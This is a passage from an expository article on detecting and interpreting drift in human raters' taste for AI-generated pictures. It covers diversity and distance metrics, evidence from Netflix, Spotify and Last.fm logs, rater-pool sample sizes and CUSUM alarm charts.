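This inference works only for some kinds of camp. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) shows that three perfectly consistent raters can produce a cycle if they rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB. But if three designers say ABC and two say CBA, the majority's order is ABC and there is no cycle. In *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003) proved that, with three options and very large samples, random rankings produce the most cycles of any population whose majority preferences are not already cyclic. Splitting a population with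 random rankings into two opposed camps can therefore only lower the rate of cycles. Small samples allow exceptions, but a low rate still can't rule out opposed camps.

The other two statistics are more useful here. If three of the five designers always ranked the designs in the reverse order of the other two, tau would average −0.2 and every majority would be 60%, both below the values expected by chance. The designers' actual figures were above the chance values, so a complete split of that kind is implausible. The designers could still be divided into camps that agree about quality and differ only about gloss.

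(Zhu and colleagues call the three tests independent, but with five raters the first two come from the same vote counts. A 3–2 split contributes −0.2 to tau, a 4–1 split 0.2 and a unanimous vote 1.)

Comparing individual designers gives more direct evidence. In the first group, for each of the five criteria, the pair that disagreed most included the same designer. In the second group, one designer was in that pair for three of the four criteria. This looks more like a single dissenter in each group than two camps, although five people are too few to show much about whether designers in general form camps.

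### Repeating the designers' study over time

Repeating the study could detect polarisation if the same designers judged the same saved pictures every year. The analyst would calculate tau for each pair of designers as well as the average across pairs.

Suppose that 20 designers have an average pairwise tau of 0.15 in year one, with no visible groups. In year two, they form two groups of ten, and tau averages 0.45 within the groups and −0.12 between them. There are 90 pairs within groups and 100 between, so the overall average is still 0.15, even though the gap between 0.45 and −0.12 shows that tastes have split.

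Any grouping method will produce groups, even from random answers. To check for this, the analyst can form the groups from half of the prompts and calculate tau on the other half. If the gap disappears there, the groups were probably due to chance. Convergence would instead raise tau for nearly all pairs of designers.

Cycles are less suited to detecting these changes. With 80 prompts, a cycle rate near 21% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so only a large change would be distinguishable from sampling noise.

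### How varied are people's choices?

Raters often pick a few favourites from a large collection instead of ranking everything. The usual measure of variety is then Shannon entropy. If p_i is the share of choices that go to style i,

H = −Σ p_i · ln p_i

Raising e to the power of the Shannon entropy, H, gives an effective number of styles. Four styles with 25% each count as four. If one has 70% and the others 10% each, they count as about 2.6.

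Hill numbers, which come from ecology, generalise this:

effective number = (Σ p_i^q)^(1/(1−q))

At q = 0, every style that anyone chose counts equally, so both examples score 4. As q approaches 1, the result approaches the entropy version. At q = 2, often called the Simpson version, common styles count for more, and the 70/10/10/10 split scores 1/0.52, or about 1.9. A low q is better for checking whether minority styles are disappearing, and a high q is better for finding a dominant style.

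Variety measured at low values of q is very sensitive to sample size. A style with 1% of the choices has a 61% chance of being absent from a sample of 50, so a smaller sample can make variety appear to fall. The periods being compared therefore need samples of equal size.

A pooled figure also can't distinguish people with broad tastes from people with different narrow ones. In the opening example, the pool's effective number of styles is 2 in both years. Calculating it for each rater and then averaging shows the change, because each rater uses both styles in year one and only one in year two.

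Hill numbers treat styles as either identical or completely different, so dividing "glossy" into "glossy portrait" and "glossy landscape" adds variety on paper. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, avoid categories by measuring how similar each item is to every other. The similarities often come from an embedding, a list of numbers with which a neural network represents an item. They form a table K, with 1 for identical items and 0 for completely different ones. With λ_i for the eigenvalues of K/n, which are the weights of the separate directions in which the n items vary, the score is

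Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ_i · ln λ_i)

For two pictures with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The score is 2 when s is 0 and 1 when s is 1. A similarity of 0.8 gives eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and a score of about 1.4.

Average dissimilarity is simpler, but it changes little once a collection is varied. Increasing the number of completely different, equally common types from 10 to 20 raises it only from 0.90 to 0.95, while the Vendi score doubles. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds versions of the score with different values of q, and recommends low q for measuring variety and infinite q for detecting duplicates.

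The Vendi score also depends on sample size, since n pictures can't score more than n. Like the Hill numbers, it measures only how varied the choices are, so it hardly changes if 70% of the choices move from glossy pictures to plain ones and the variety within each style is similar.

### How far apart are two periods?

Jensen–Shannon divergence detects such a move. It compares the entropy of the two periods' average distribution with the average of their separate entropies:

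JSD = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the shares of four styles change from 70/10/10/10 to 10/70/10/10, the effective number of styles stays the same, but the divergence is 0.37.

It is almost never exactly 0 in practice. Two samples of 50 independent choices from the same four-style population differ by about 0.02 on average, and by more if there are more styles.

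For embeddings, analysts can use maximum mean discrepancy, which needs no categories. In its squared form it is

MMD² = average similarity within year one + average similarity within year two − 2 · average similarity between the years

If the pictures people chose have an average similarity of 0.60 within year one, 0.64 within year two and 0.55 between the two years, the result is 0.60 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.14. The number has no everyday meaning and doesn't show which features changed.

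A permutation test shows whether chance could explain either distance:

1. Calculate the distance between the two years.
2. Shuffle the year labels among the raters, keeping all of each rater's choices together.
3. Calculate the distance again, and repeat this several thousand times.
4. Find how often a shuffled distance is at least as large as the real one.

Shuffling individual votes would be a serious mistake, because one person's votes tend to be alike. In an extreme case, each year has 20 raters with 100 votes each, and every rater either always or never chooses gloss. Treating the votes as independent then gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points for the change in the pool's average, when the true figure is about 16.

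If the same people took part in both years, the analyst should instead choose people at random and swap the two year labels on each one's responses. This also keeps changes in the pool's membership out of the comparison. But the test needs enough people to detect a change. With the five designers in one of Zhu and colleagues' groups, there would be only 32 ways to swap the labels, and swapping everyone's gives the same distance as swapping no one's. The smallest possible p-value would be 2/32, or about 0.06, so even a complete reversal of taste could not reach the usual 5% level.

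### Embeddings age too

An embedding model captures the distinctions that were common in its training data. A model trained mainly on pictures from before 2022 might place many later styles of AI illustration close together. As those styles spread, a Vendi score based on this model would fall, even if viewers found the pictures very different. Switching to a newer model halfway through the study would make the score jump.

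Analysts should apply the same model to both periods, then repeat the calculation with a model from a different year. If the two results differ on whether variety rose or fell, people can sort a sample of the pictures by similarity to show which model is closer to human perception.

Models that predict people's preferences pose a greater risk because they reflect the taste of a particular group. Zhu and colleagues tested three on the designers' choices. The best, trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons of AI-generated images, matched the majority on 54.3% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The difference here was mainly in subject matter, photographs versus graphic design, but a model trained on one year's votes could predict a later year's taste poorly for similar reasons.

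### Less variety on offer

A fall in the variety of what people choose may come entirely from a change in what they are offered. Suppose raters have no preference and choose at random. If the pictures they see are split evenly among four styles, the effective number of styles among their choices will be 4. If the generators then start producing 70% glossy pictures and 10% of each of the other three styles, the Simpson version of this number will fall to 1.9, even though the raters still have no preference.

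Output can become less varied for reasons unrelated to any audience. Friedman and Dieng found that some older image generators produced less varied pictures than their training data, even when the generators covered every labelled type of image. No viewers were choosing the pictures, so the loss of variety came from the generators.

Dividing the number of times people choose a style by the number of times they see it partly corrects for changes in supply. In the example, raters choose every style at the same rate in both years, so the apparent narrowing disappears. Calculating this rate requires a record of everything the raters saw, including what they passed over, and listening and viewing logs often lack one. The rate also can't show how much people like a style that is no longer supplied. To measure that, researchers have to show raters a fixed set with equal numbers of pictures in each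 style, including styles that hardly anyone still produces.

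## What can the choices of whole user populations show?

Companies rarely show all their users the same fixed set of pictures, but they do have logs of what people clicked, played or bought, often for millions of people. A click depends partly on taste, but also on what was available, what the screen showed, what the item cost and what the person is used to. Users may therefore click on glossy pictures more often than they did last year without liking gloss more.

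Suppose half of an app's users click on 20% of the glossy pictures they see, and the other half click on only 4%. Everyone clicks on 10% of the plain ones. If the app shows everyone both styles equally often, people click on 12% of the glossy pictures, which get about 55% of all clicks. The company then improves its recommender, the software that decides what each person sees, so that people who like gloss see only glossy pictures and the others see only plain ones. The click rate for glossy pictures rises from 12% to 20% and their share of clicks rises to 67%, but nobody's taste has changed. Dividing clicks by the number of times people saw each style doesn't remove this effect, because the app still shows both styles equally often overall.

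A larger catalogue can also change what people choose. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) studied listeners who started using the music streaming service Spotify. It found that adopting Spotify made people's listening less alike, after accounting for the increase in similarity expected from access to more music alone.

Price also affects what people choose. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) found in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* that subscribers chose much more varied music for themselves than free users did. They attribute this to limits on the free version, such as a cap on skipping songs. A discount that turned free users into subscribers could therefore make the public's taste look broader.

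### A jump in Netflix ratings

In *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, Koren (2009) analysed more than 100 million ratings that about half a million Netflix customers gave to 17,770 films between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005. Early in 2004, the average rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to above 3.6.

Koren considered three explanations for the higher ratings from early 2004. Netflix might have become better at matching people with films, people might have started giving higher ratings in general, or newer customers might have had less refined taste. The third fails because customers who had been rating films since before 2003 also gave higher ratings from that point.

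To examine the other two, Koren used a model that splits each rating into parts:

rating = μ + b_i(t) + b_u(t) + q_i · p_u(t)

Here μ is the average of all ratings, b_i is how far film i is above or below that average, and b_u is how generously user u rates. In Koren's example, the average is 3.7, *Titanic* is 0.5 stars better than average, and Joe rates 0.3 stars lower than most people, so the first three terms add up to 3.9. The last term raises or lowers this prediction according to how well the film suits the user. The numbers in q_i describe the film's qualities, and those in p_u describe how much the user likes each quality.

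From early 2004, the matching term rose steadily, while the rest of the model jumped once. Koren takes the rise as a sign that Netflix was getting better at matching people with films, as in the example of the app. The rise doesn't prove this, since the term would also rise if people's tastes moved towards the films they were already watching. The jump looks more like a change in how people used the stars. Koren suggests that Netflix may have changed the labels, for instance from "superb movie" to "loved it", but did not have the information to check.

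Films also received higher ratings the longer they had been in the data. Koren looked at films first rated at least 1,500 days earlier, to exclude the 2004 jump. The matching term kept rising with a film's age, but the other terms did not. People may try a new film even if it doesn't quite suit their taste, but choose an old one more carefully. Ratings of an old style of picture could rise in the same way if its admirers are the only people who still look for it.

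A later version of *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* shows how much of the variation came from how people rated. With no matching term and nothing changing over time, the model's typical error was 0.9799 stars. Letting each film's popularity change reduced the error only to 0.9771. Also letting each user's generosity and use of the scale change, even from day to day, reduced it to 0.9555. A user's ratings on a given day tended to cluster around one value, perhaps because of the user's mood or because someone else in the household was using the account.

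Koren also tried giving less weight to older ratings, as Son and colleagues did with old votes, but predictions were best with no discount. The two results are compatible because Son and colleagues simulated large changes in preference, whereas Netflix users kept many of their old preferences and had rated so few films that Koren needed all the information in their ratings.

### Beer drinkers who learn to like hops

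People may also change because they gain experience. McAuley and Leskovec (2013), in *From Amateurs to Connoisseurs*, studied about 15 million reviews of beer, wine, food and films by 1.1 million users. Their model has five levels of experience, each with its own version of the rating formula. A user can start at any level and move up at any speed, but cannot move down.

They compared this model with one in which the whole community moves through the stages together. Two people should rate most alike at the same date if tastes change because of a general fashion, but at the same level of experience, even if they joined years apart, if tastes change because of experience. The model with individual progress predicted users' latest reviews better, with a squared error about 10% lower on average than the next-best model.

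Some of this advantage may come from differences in taste that users had from the start, rather than from changes in their taste. Users can enter at the top level and stay there, so the model can also improve its predictions by sorting people into five types.

The clearest example of an acquired taste comes from the website RateBeer. The least experienced users rated almost all lagers higher than the most experienced users did, and rated almost all strong ales, which are more bitter, lower. The gap reached half a star for some beers. The two groups' ratings had similar averages and a similar spread, so the gap is hard to explain by one group rating more harshly or using more of the scale.

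If experienced users began writing a larger share of a strong ale's ratings, its average rating would rise, even though new beginners would still rate it as earlier beginners did.

Users who stopped reviewing had gained experience more slowly than those who stayed, although both groups started at about the same level. People with a hundred reviews are therefore not typical of everyone who joined, and a study that followed only them would probably exaggerate how much most drinkers' tastes change.

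### How stable is listening on Spotify?

Anderson and colleagues used the listening records of more than 100 million Spotify users, who played songs about 70 billion times over 28 days in July 2019. They measured how similar each subscriber's songs were to one another, using an embedding that places songs close together if they often appear in the same playlists.

The scores for July 2018 correlated at 0.72 with those for the next month and at 0.56 with those a year later. If the difference between neighbouring months is all noise, the reliability is 0.72. People's real breadth of listening then has a year-to-year correlation of about 0.56/0.72, or 0.78, so most people's breadth changed fairly little. However, a listener who gave up metal for an equally narrow range of jazz would keep the same score.

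Nearly everyone's recommended listening was less varied than the listening they chose for themselves. People whose listening became more varied over the year also moved away from recommendations. Neither result shows that recommendations narrow taste, because people may turn to them when they want less variety.

An experiment gives better evidence about cause. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, randomly assigned Spotify users to receive either personalised podcast recommendations or other ones. Personalisation increased listening, but it made each person's podcasts less varied and different people's podcasts less alike. It also seemed to affect which podcasts people found elsewhere in the app. This effect could reflect a change in taste or a new habit, such as returning to a podcast that Spotify had recommended.

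The effect may depend on the listener and on who makes the recommendation. *Follow the guides* (2021) found that recommendations from algorithms and from human editors could push the variety of people's listening in opposite directions, depending on the type of user.

The order of a playlist can change what people play. Anderson and colleagues ran a one-week test with 540,000 users of Spotify's free version, who listened to playlists of songs from particular decades. Spotify randomly assigned them different methods of ranking the songs. Ranking by similarity to the user's earlier listening, rather than by popularity, increased the number of songs played by 10% among people with varied listening and by 26% among people with narrow listening.

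A company's log can also change because some kinds of listener leave. Among equally active Spotify subscribers, those with varied listening were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave within a year. The average listener's taste could therefore seem to broaden even if nobody's taste had changed.

### Does musical taste narrow with age?

*Soundtracks of Our Lives* (Golubovikj, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2025) used a much longer record from Last.fm, a website that logs the music its users play. The data cover 15 years, more than 40,000 users and 542 million plays, according to the University of Gothenburg's *We get less favourite songs as we age*. Teenagers mostly listened to current popular music and shared many favourites. Listening became more varied as people entered adulthood and later narrowed. Older listeners still played new music, but they often returned to songs from their youth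 and shared fewer favourites with people their own age.

The study covered fifteen years, so it could not follow anyone from age 15 to 65. The full pattern depends on comparing people born in different decades, so growing older may not be the only cause. Older listeners also have more years of music to choose from, which could give them fewer favourites in common even if their tastes were as similar as those of teenagers.

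The older users were probably also unusual for their age. *Online Music Listening Culture of Kids and Adolescents* (2019) found that only 38% of users in an earlier set of Last.fm data gave their age, and that about two-thirds of those were 25 or younger. A 60-year-old who logs every song on a website with so many young users may not listen to the same music as most 60-year-olds, or in the same way.

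According to *Unveiling the Listener Structure Underlying K-pop's Global Success* (2025), each log entry gives the user, artist, album, track and time, and the plays come from services such as Spotify and YouTube. The log doesn't show why anyone played a song, so an analyst can't tell whether a 50-year-old looked for a song from 1985 or a recommender played it.

### What happens when a crowd discovers an artist?

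Film soundtracks offer a way to study how attention affects choices. *Before They Were Cool* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), by the team that studied Arena's voters, uses the listening histories of 594,415 Last.fm users from 2005 to 2013. It identifies 78 artists whose number of new listeners suddenly tripled without a new release. One was Kavinsky, whose music appeared in the 2011 film *Drive*.

The study tested whether the artists' existing fans would leave once the music became popular. It compared these fans with fans of similar artists whose popularity had not surged and whose latest album was about as old.

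| What existing fans did in the next six months | Artists with a surge | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped, among those who had been listening | 25.8% | 29.1% |
| Came back, among those who had drifted away | 29.6% | 25.0% |

The two sets of fans barely differed in the six months before the surge. Afterwards, existing fans also gave a larger share of their plays to the song that most newcomers were playing. Someone who stopped listening to Kavinsky and returned after seeing *Drive* may have liked the music just as much all along, so a reminder can increase plays without any change in taste.

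The average number of plays per listener fell by 9% compared with similar artists, probably because the audience now included many new people who played the artist less. An analyst who hadn't followed the original fans might have thought that they were losing interest.

The evidence on how often existing fans listened is weaker. The share of months in which they played the artist rose by 2.8 percentage points relative to the comparison fans, but it had already begun to rise before the surge. If that earlier trend had continued in a straight line, it would account for the whole increase.

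None of these records covers the years since AI-generated songs and pictures became common. Even the Last.fm data on age stop in early 2020. A newer log would need to identify the AI-generated items, because a rise in their plays might only mean that there are far more of them.

### Baby names and random copying

First names avoid some of these problems. They cost nothing, companies hardly advertise them, and parents can choose almost any name they know. The sociologist Stanley Lieberson therefore used first names to study how fashions change without commercial pressure.

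In 2003 Matthew Hahn and Alexander Bentley compared the popularity of American names with a model of random copying. Suppose N parents name a baby each year. With a small probability μ, a parent invents a name. Otherwise, the parent picks one of last year's babies at random and copies its name. If a name has a share p of this year's babies, then next year

expected share = (1 − μ) · p

standard deviation ≈ √(p(1 − p)/N)

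With 10,000 babies a year, a name with a 1% share will typically move up or down by about 0.1 percentage points each year. These movements accumulate because each year's parents copy the previous year's names. After 25 years, ignoring invented names, the standard deviation of the total change is about 0.5 points, so the name could easily have gained or lost half its share.

Fashions change in this model even though parents never prefer one name to another. The model also predicts a few very common names, many rare ones and a steady turnover among the most popular. Hahn and Bentley found that the distribution of name frequencies kept much the same shape through the twentieth century, while the names changed.

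A good fit doesn't prove that parents copy at random, because other processes can produce similar patterns. Random copying across a whole country would also be far too slow to double a name's share from 1% to 2% in a decade. With two million babies a year, the standard deviation of that share is only about 0.035 percentage points after 25 years. Random copying could double the share in a decade only if parents copied from a much smaller number of people.

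Chen and colleagues cite Jonah Berger and Gaël Le Mens's finding that names that rose quickly in popularity tended to fall quickly too. This also conflicts with the simple model of random copying, in which two names with the same share today have the same prospects, even if one has been rising fast and the other has been steady for years. Parents may therefore be avoiding names that look like fads.

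In 2014 Alberto Acerbi and Bentley looked for such preferences by checking how American names and Last.fm listening departed from the model. For example, if people avoid whatever is most popular, the top of the list should change faster than the model predicts. But total counts can't show whether individuals changed their minds, especially for names, since different parents choose each year.

A recommender can produce something like random copying. If an app shows each style in proportion to last month's clicks, a style that got extra clicks by chance last month will appear more often this month. Its popularity can drift even if users like every style equally.

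### Showing some items at random

Companies can get better evidence by choosing a small share of recommendations at random, perhaps one in a hundred. In the earlier example of the app, everyone would sometimes see glossy pictures in these random slots, including people who dislike them. The click rate in these slots would stay at 12% after the company improved its recommender, even though it rose to 20% in the full log.

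If the rate in the random slots rose to 15%, that would suggest people had become more willing to click on glossy pictures. With 20,000 independent views each year, the change would have a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so chance could not plausibly explain it. The analyst would still have to check whether the same kinds of people were using the app and whether the pictures around the random slots had changed. Comparing glossy with plain pictures in these slots would also help, since a rise for both might only mean people were clicking more overall.

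### Keeping some users on the old system

A held-out group is a random sample of users who keep the old recommender, unchanged, while everyone else gets the new one. Suppose glossy pictures start with 55% of clicks in both groups. A year later, they get 58% in the held-out group and 68% among everyone else. The new recommender accounts for the 10-point difference between the groups, and something else caused the 3-point rise they share.

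Those 10 points could reflect a change in what people saw, a change in what they like, or both. To find out, the company can ask both groups to choose from a fixed menu of glossy and plain pictures at the start and end of the year. Everyone sees the same pictures, in a random order and at no cost. If both groups chose a glossy picture 60% of the time at the start, the results a year later might be:

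| Held-out group | Everyone else | Simplest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | The new recommender changed what people saw but not what they like |
| 60% | 66% | The new recommender changed people's preferences |
| 66% | 66% | Something outside the recommender affected everyone |

The second result would need a follow-up, because people may briefly prefer what they have just been seeing. The first result could also miss a change if the menu had too few pictures or too few users chose from it.

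The held-out recommender has to stay unchanged. If it keeps learning from the clicks of people on the new system, their behaviour will affect what the held-out group sees. The company should also check whether more people leave one group than the other. A test as short as Spotify's one-week experiment can show how a ranking affects plays, but it provides little evidence of lasting changes in taste.

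### Asking people as well as watching them

People may keep playing songs they no longer like much, or like songs they never play. A company can check for this by asking the same users every few months how much they like particular songs and comparing their answers with what they play. If people play a band half as often but rate its songs as highly as before, habit or the recommender is a more likely cause than a change in taste. If their ratings of the band fall while their ratings of other bands stay the same, they have probably come to like it less.

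Researchers have linked the two kinds of data, though usually not to measure drift. In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (2025), 64 people rated descriptions of their musical taste that language models had written from their listening histories. All 64 worked for the streaming service Deezer, so they may have known more about music than most of its users. *Familiarizing with Music* (2025) cites a study in which people who scored higher on a questionnaire about musical sophistication listened to more varied music. Repeating such questionnaires would show whether changes in people's answers go with changes in their listening.

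People who answer surveys may differ from those who ignore them. Unlike most survey researchers, the company can check for this, because it has listening records for both groups. If the people who answer have started listening to a band less and the others haven't, the survey doesn't represent the whole user population well.

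## How should a rater pool be monitored, and how should an alarm be read?

A company that pays its own raters has more control than one that only has a log of clicks, because it decides what each rater sees and can ask the same questions every month. In this example, the raters compare pictures from image generators, and the company wants to know whether they are coming to like gloss more. Its monitoring scheme consists of:

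- a hidden set of 240 pairs of saved pictures, each showing the same subject in a glossy and a plain version
- a core of 110 returning raters, who each judge 20 of the pairs every month and so see the whole set once a year
- about 70 newcomers a month, who each judge 20 pairs in their first session
- a permanent ID for each rater, with a record of their country, age, gender, arrival date, recruitment source and screen, and whether they paint or use image generators
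- two questions on every pair: which picture the rater prefers, with no option for a tie, and whether each picture is acceptable

Chen and colleagues recommend asking for both judgments on every comparison. On Arena, a voter who rejects both answers never says which one is better.

Returning raters start at different points in the set, so every pair gets about 15 votes a month. Half of the raters, chosen at random, see their 20 pairs in a separate session before any other work that month, and the other half see them mixed in with new pictures. If each pair takes 15 seconds, the total rating time is about 15 hours a month.

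### How many votes are enough?

Say the company wants to detect a rise from 60% to 65% in the share of votes for the glossy picture. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size (the power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. With p₁ and p₂ for the two shares, each period needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

votes, which comes to about 1,470. The formula assumes independent votes, but someone who likes gloss will choose it again and again. If each rater gives m votes and any two votes from the same rater correlate at ρ, the company has to multiply the total by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, the requirements are:

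| Votes per rater | Design effect | Votes per period | Raters per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1,470 | 1,470 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 2,060 | 410 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 4,250 | 213 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 16,000 | 160 |

The company needs at least about 147 raters, however many votes each person gives. The scheme recruits 213 newcomers every three months, so the company can compare newcomers from different quarters.

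Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) show in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that ignoring this problem can lead to a large underestimate of how many ratings are needed. In one of their data sets, the same people had rated the toxicity of online comments in batches of 20. When the analysis took the batches into account, the number of ratings needed to tell two simulated AI systems apart rose from 500 to 2,500 on some measures and to 1,000 on others. The fivefold figure is rough because they tried only a few totals. They also note that many data sets lack the permanent rater IDs this correction requires.

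### What returning raters save

Comparing returning raters with their own earlier votes removes the differences between people that don't change. If r is the correlation between raters' shares of glossy choices in two months, the number of raters needed falls from 213 to

213 × (1 − r)

With 20 votes a month and the same correlation of 0.1 between single votes, r would be 0.69 if raters' tastes didn't change relative to one another. The company would then need 66 raters. If their tastes shift a little and r is 0.5, it needs 107, which is why the core has 110.

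The saving is probably larger for the acceptability question, because some people are much stricter than others. If answers to that question correlate at 0.4 within a rater, detecting the same five-point change takes about 630 new raters in each period. If the differences in strictness between returning raters stay the same, about 44 of them could detect it. The core is much better than the newcomers at detecting a threshold shift, but it can't show whether people outside it have changed too.

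### More raters cannot make up for too few pairs

The sample sizes so far are enough for a claim about these 240 pairs. A claim about glossy pictures in general also depends on how many pairs there are. If the change in votes varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the chance of detecting an average rise of five points is roughly:

| Number of pairs | With 4,250 votes per period | With unlimited votes |
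|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% | 35% |
| 40 | 55% | 89% |
| 240 | 75% | Over 99% |

With ten pairs, even a million raters would probably miss the change. The true figures for ten pairs are even lower, because the analyst also has to estimate how much the pairs vary. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments in which samples of participants* makes the same point about psychology experiments, where adding participants raises power only toward a limit set by the sample of stimuli, and that limit may be low.

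### When to raise an alarm

The company could test each month against the baseline, but a slow change might never produce one striking month. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small departures from the baseline until they amount to something. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for detecting a decline in the quality of factory output, as Gandy and Lau (2012), in *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate*, recount. For a rise, the running total is

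S = max(0, previous S + this month's share − baseline − allowance)

The allowance stops ordinary fluctuations from accumulating in the total. A second total tracks falls in the same way. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives half a standard deviation as a common allowance and four standard deviations as a common alarm threshold.

In the company's first year, the share of votes for gloss varied around 60% with a standard deviation of 2 points from month to month. The allowance is therefore 1 point, and the alarm goes off above 8. The second year begins like this:

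| Month | Share choosing gloss | Share minus 61 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 59% | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 62% | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 63% | +2 | 3 |
| 5 | 61% | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 63% | +2 | 5 |
| 7 | 63% | +2 | 7 |
| 8 | 63% | +2 | 9 (alarm) |

No single month was more than 1.5 standard deviations from the baseline, so a separate test each month would have found nothing.

According to tables published by the software company SAS, a two-sided chart with these settings gives a false alarm about once every 168 months on average. It detects a sudden, lasting shift of 5 points in 2.6 months, a shift of 2 points in 8.4 months and a shift of 1 point in more than two years. If the share rose gradually, by half a point a month with no noise, the alarm would go off in the eighth month, when the share had already reached 64%.

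These figures assume that the company knows the baseline and the normal variation exactly, and that one month's noise is unrelated to the next month's. The company should estimate the variation from the monthly results themselves, because the formula for sampling error leaves out anything that affects everyone at once, such as a news story about AI art.

A chart of the average can't detect a pool that splits into opposed camps. In *Statistical process control charts for measuring and monitoring temporal consistency of ratings*, Omar proposes separate charts for the mean and the standard deviation of exam ratings. The company could chart the standard deviation of individual raters' shares of glossy choices, which would normally be about 19 points.

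### Watching forty styles at once

If the company gives each of 40 styles its own reference pairs and tests each style every month at the 5% level, it will get about two false alarms a month when nothing has changed. With CUSUM charts it will get nearly three a year. Raising the alarm threshold from four standard deviations to five reduces this to about one a year, but increases the time to detect a 2-point shift from 8.4 months to 10.4. For most companies, having fewer false alarms is worth the longer delay. The increase is small because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms (Halme and Koivunen, 2026, *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*).

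Gandy and Lau's method adjusts the threshold every month. It converts the 40 chart values into p-values and sorts them from smallest to largest, then signals every style up to the last one whose p-value is below 0.05 × (its position in the list / 40). A style that moves alone needs a p-value below 0.00125, but if ten styles move together, 0.0125 is enough for each. In any month, the expected proportion of false signals among all signals is then at most 5%. Their proof assumes independent charts, but charts based on the same raters' votes are not independent.

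The guarantee also doesn't cover a company that waits for a chart to signal before writing a report. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that any method with a finite average time to a false alarm will eventually raise one. If no style has changed, every change in that report will be false. They propose an error limit that grows in proportion to the length of monitoring. Keeping the expected proportion of false findings below 10% over two years requires a limit of 0.10/24 per month. This implies an average wait of at least 240 months for the first false alarm in any style, about twenty times as long as the 40 charts with the higher threshold provide.

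Factories usually reset the chart after an alarm because they have repaired the machine. Gandy and Lau let it keep running, with a ceiling on its total. In a simulated example, the process was off target from time 20 to 60. Their chart signalled from 33 to 66, while the same chart without a ceiling signalled until 86. For a rater pool, their chart helps distinguish a fashion that fades after a few months from taste drift, which by definition lasts.

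### Reading an alarm

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes CUSUM charts for tracking how often doctors disagree with an AI that grades medical software. It treats an alarm as a reason to review the software, the grader, the grading rules and the mix of cases. For a pool of people rating pictures, the equivalents are the image files and website, the raters, the wording of the questions, and which pairs people saw. Some of these checks, such as confirming that nobody changed the image compression, take minutes.

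The company also needs new votes, because the votes that set off the alarm tend to exaggerate the change, through regression to the mean. It would be better to use different pairs as well. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends new but comparable stimuli, so that a result doesn't depend on peculiarities of the original ones. The company can store a set of pairs with baseline votes for this purpose.

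If the change is still there, the other parts of the scheme help to explain it:

| Pattern | Most likely reading | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability falls while the order of preference holds | Threshold shift | Raters look more closely and notice more flaws, or like all the pictures less |
| The order changes within returning raters | Taste drift | Practice at judging, a change in the display, or raters who now let an AI vote |
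| The change appears only among newcomers | Composition change | People outside the pool have changed, and returning raters have settled habits |
| The change vanishes after reweighting | Composition change | The trait used for reweighting changed along with people's taste |
| The change appears only when new items are mixed in | Context effect | A lasting change that is too small to detect in the other sessions |

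It is easy to conclude wrongly that a shift occurred only among newcomers. For example, newcomers' votes for gloss might rise by 4.5 points and returning raters' by 2.5, each with a standard error of about 1.8. Only the first rise is statistically significant, but the difference between them is 2 points with a standard error of 2.5, which is no evidence that the groups changed differently. The same applies to the two kinds of session. Each contains only half of the raters, so on its own it can reliably detect only shifts of about 7 points or more.

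Reweighting can hide a real change in taste. Suppose raters who use image generators choose gloss 75% of the time and other raters choose it 55% of the time. If those who use generators make up a quarter of the pool, the average is 60%. If their share grows to half, the average rises to 65%, and weighting them back to a quarter returns it to 60%. This correction is right if the share grew because the company recruited more of them. But if existing raters took up image generators and came to like gloss as a result, reweighting removes a real change in their taste. The company should therefore reweight by traits as they were when each rater joined, and check whether returning raters' own votes have changed.

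### Correct the ratings or follow the new taste?

Suppose raters found 62% of last year's pictures acceptable at the time, and find 62% of a new generator's pictures acceptable this year. If acceptability has fallen by 8 points on the reference pictures, the new generator would score about 70% by last year's standard. Without correcting for that fall, the company can't tell whether the generator has improved. Standards can also loosen. Chen and colleagues cite an online labour market where average feedback rose sharply without a matching rise in quality, so a good score became less and less informative to employers.

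The case for following current taste is that the company makes pictures for people today. If they now reject pictures that were acceptable last year, a corrected score of 70% won't make them like those pictures. The old standard also has no special authority, since it only reflects what raters thought when the company happened to start measuring.

Following a change in raters' taste has its own risk if the generator helped cause the change. Raters who see thousands of glossy pictures may come to prefer them, and a company that trains on their votes will then produce even glossier ones. Raters may also have changed in ways that the company's customers haven't, in which case there is little reason to follow them.

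Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both a fixed-standard measure and a current one. This seems right, as long as the company decides beforehand which measure it will use for which purpose. Otherwise, it may quote whichever is more flattering. The fixed standard suits claims about progress, and the current one suits deciding whether a generator is good enough to release.

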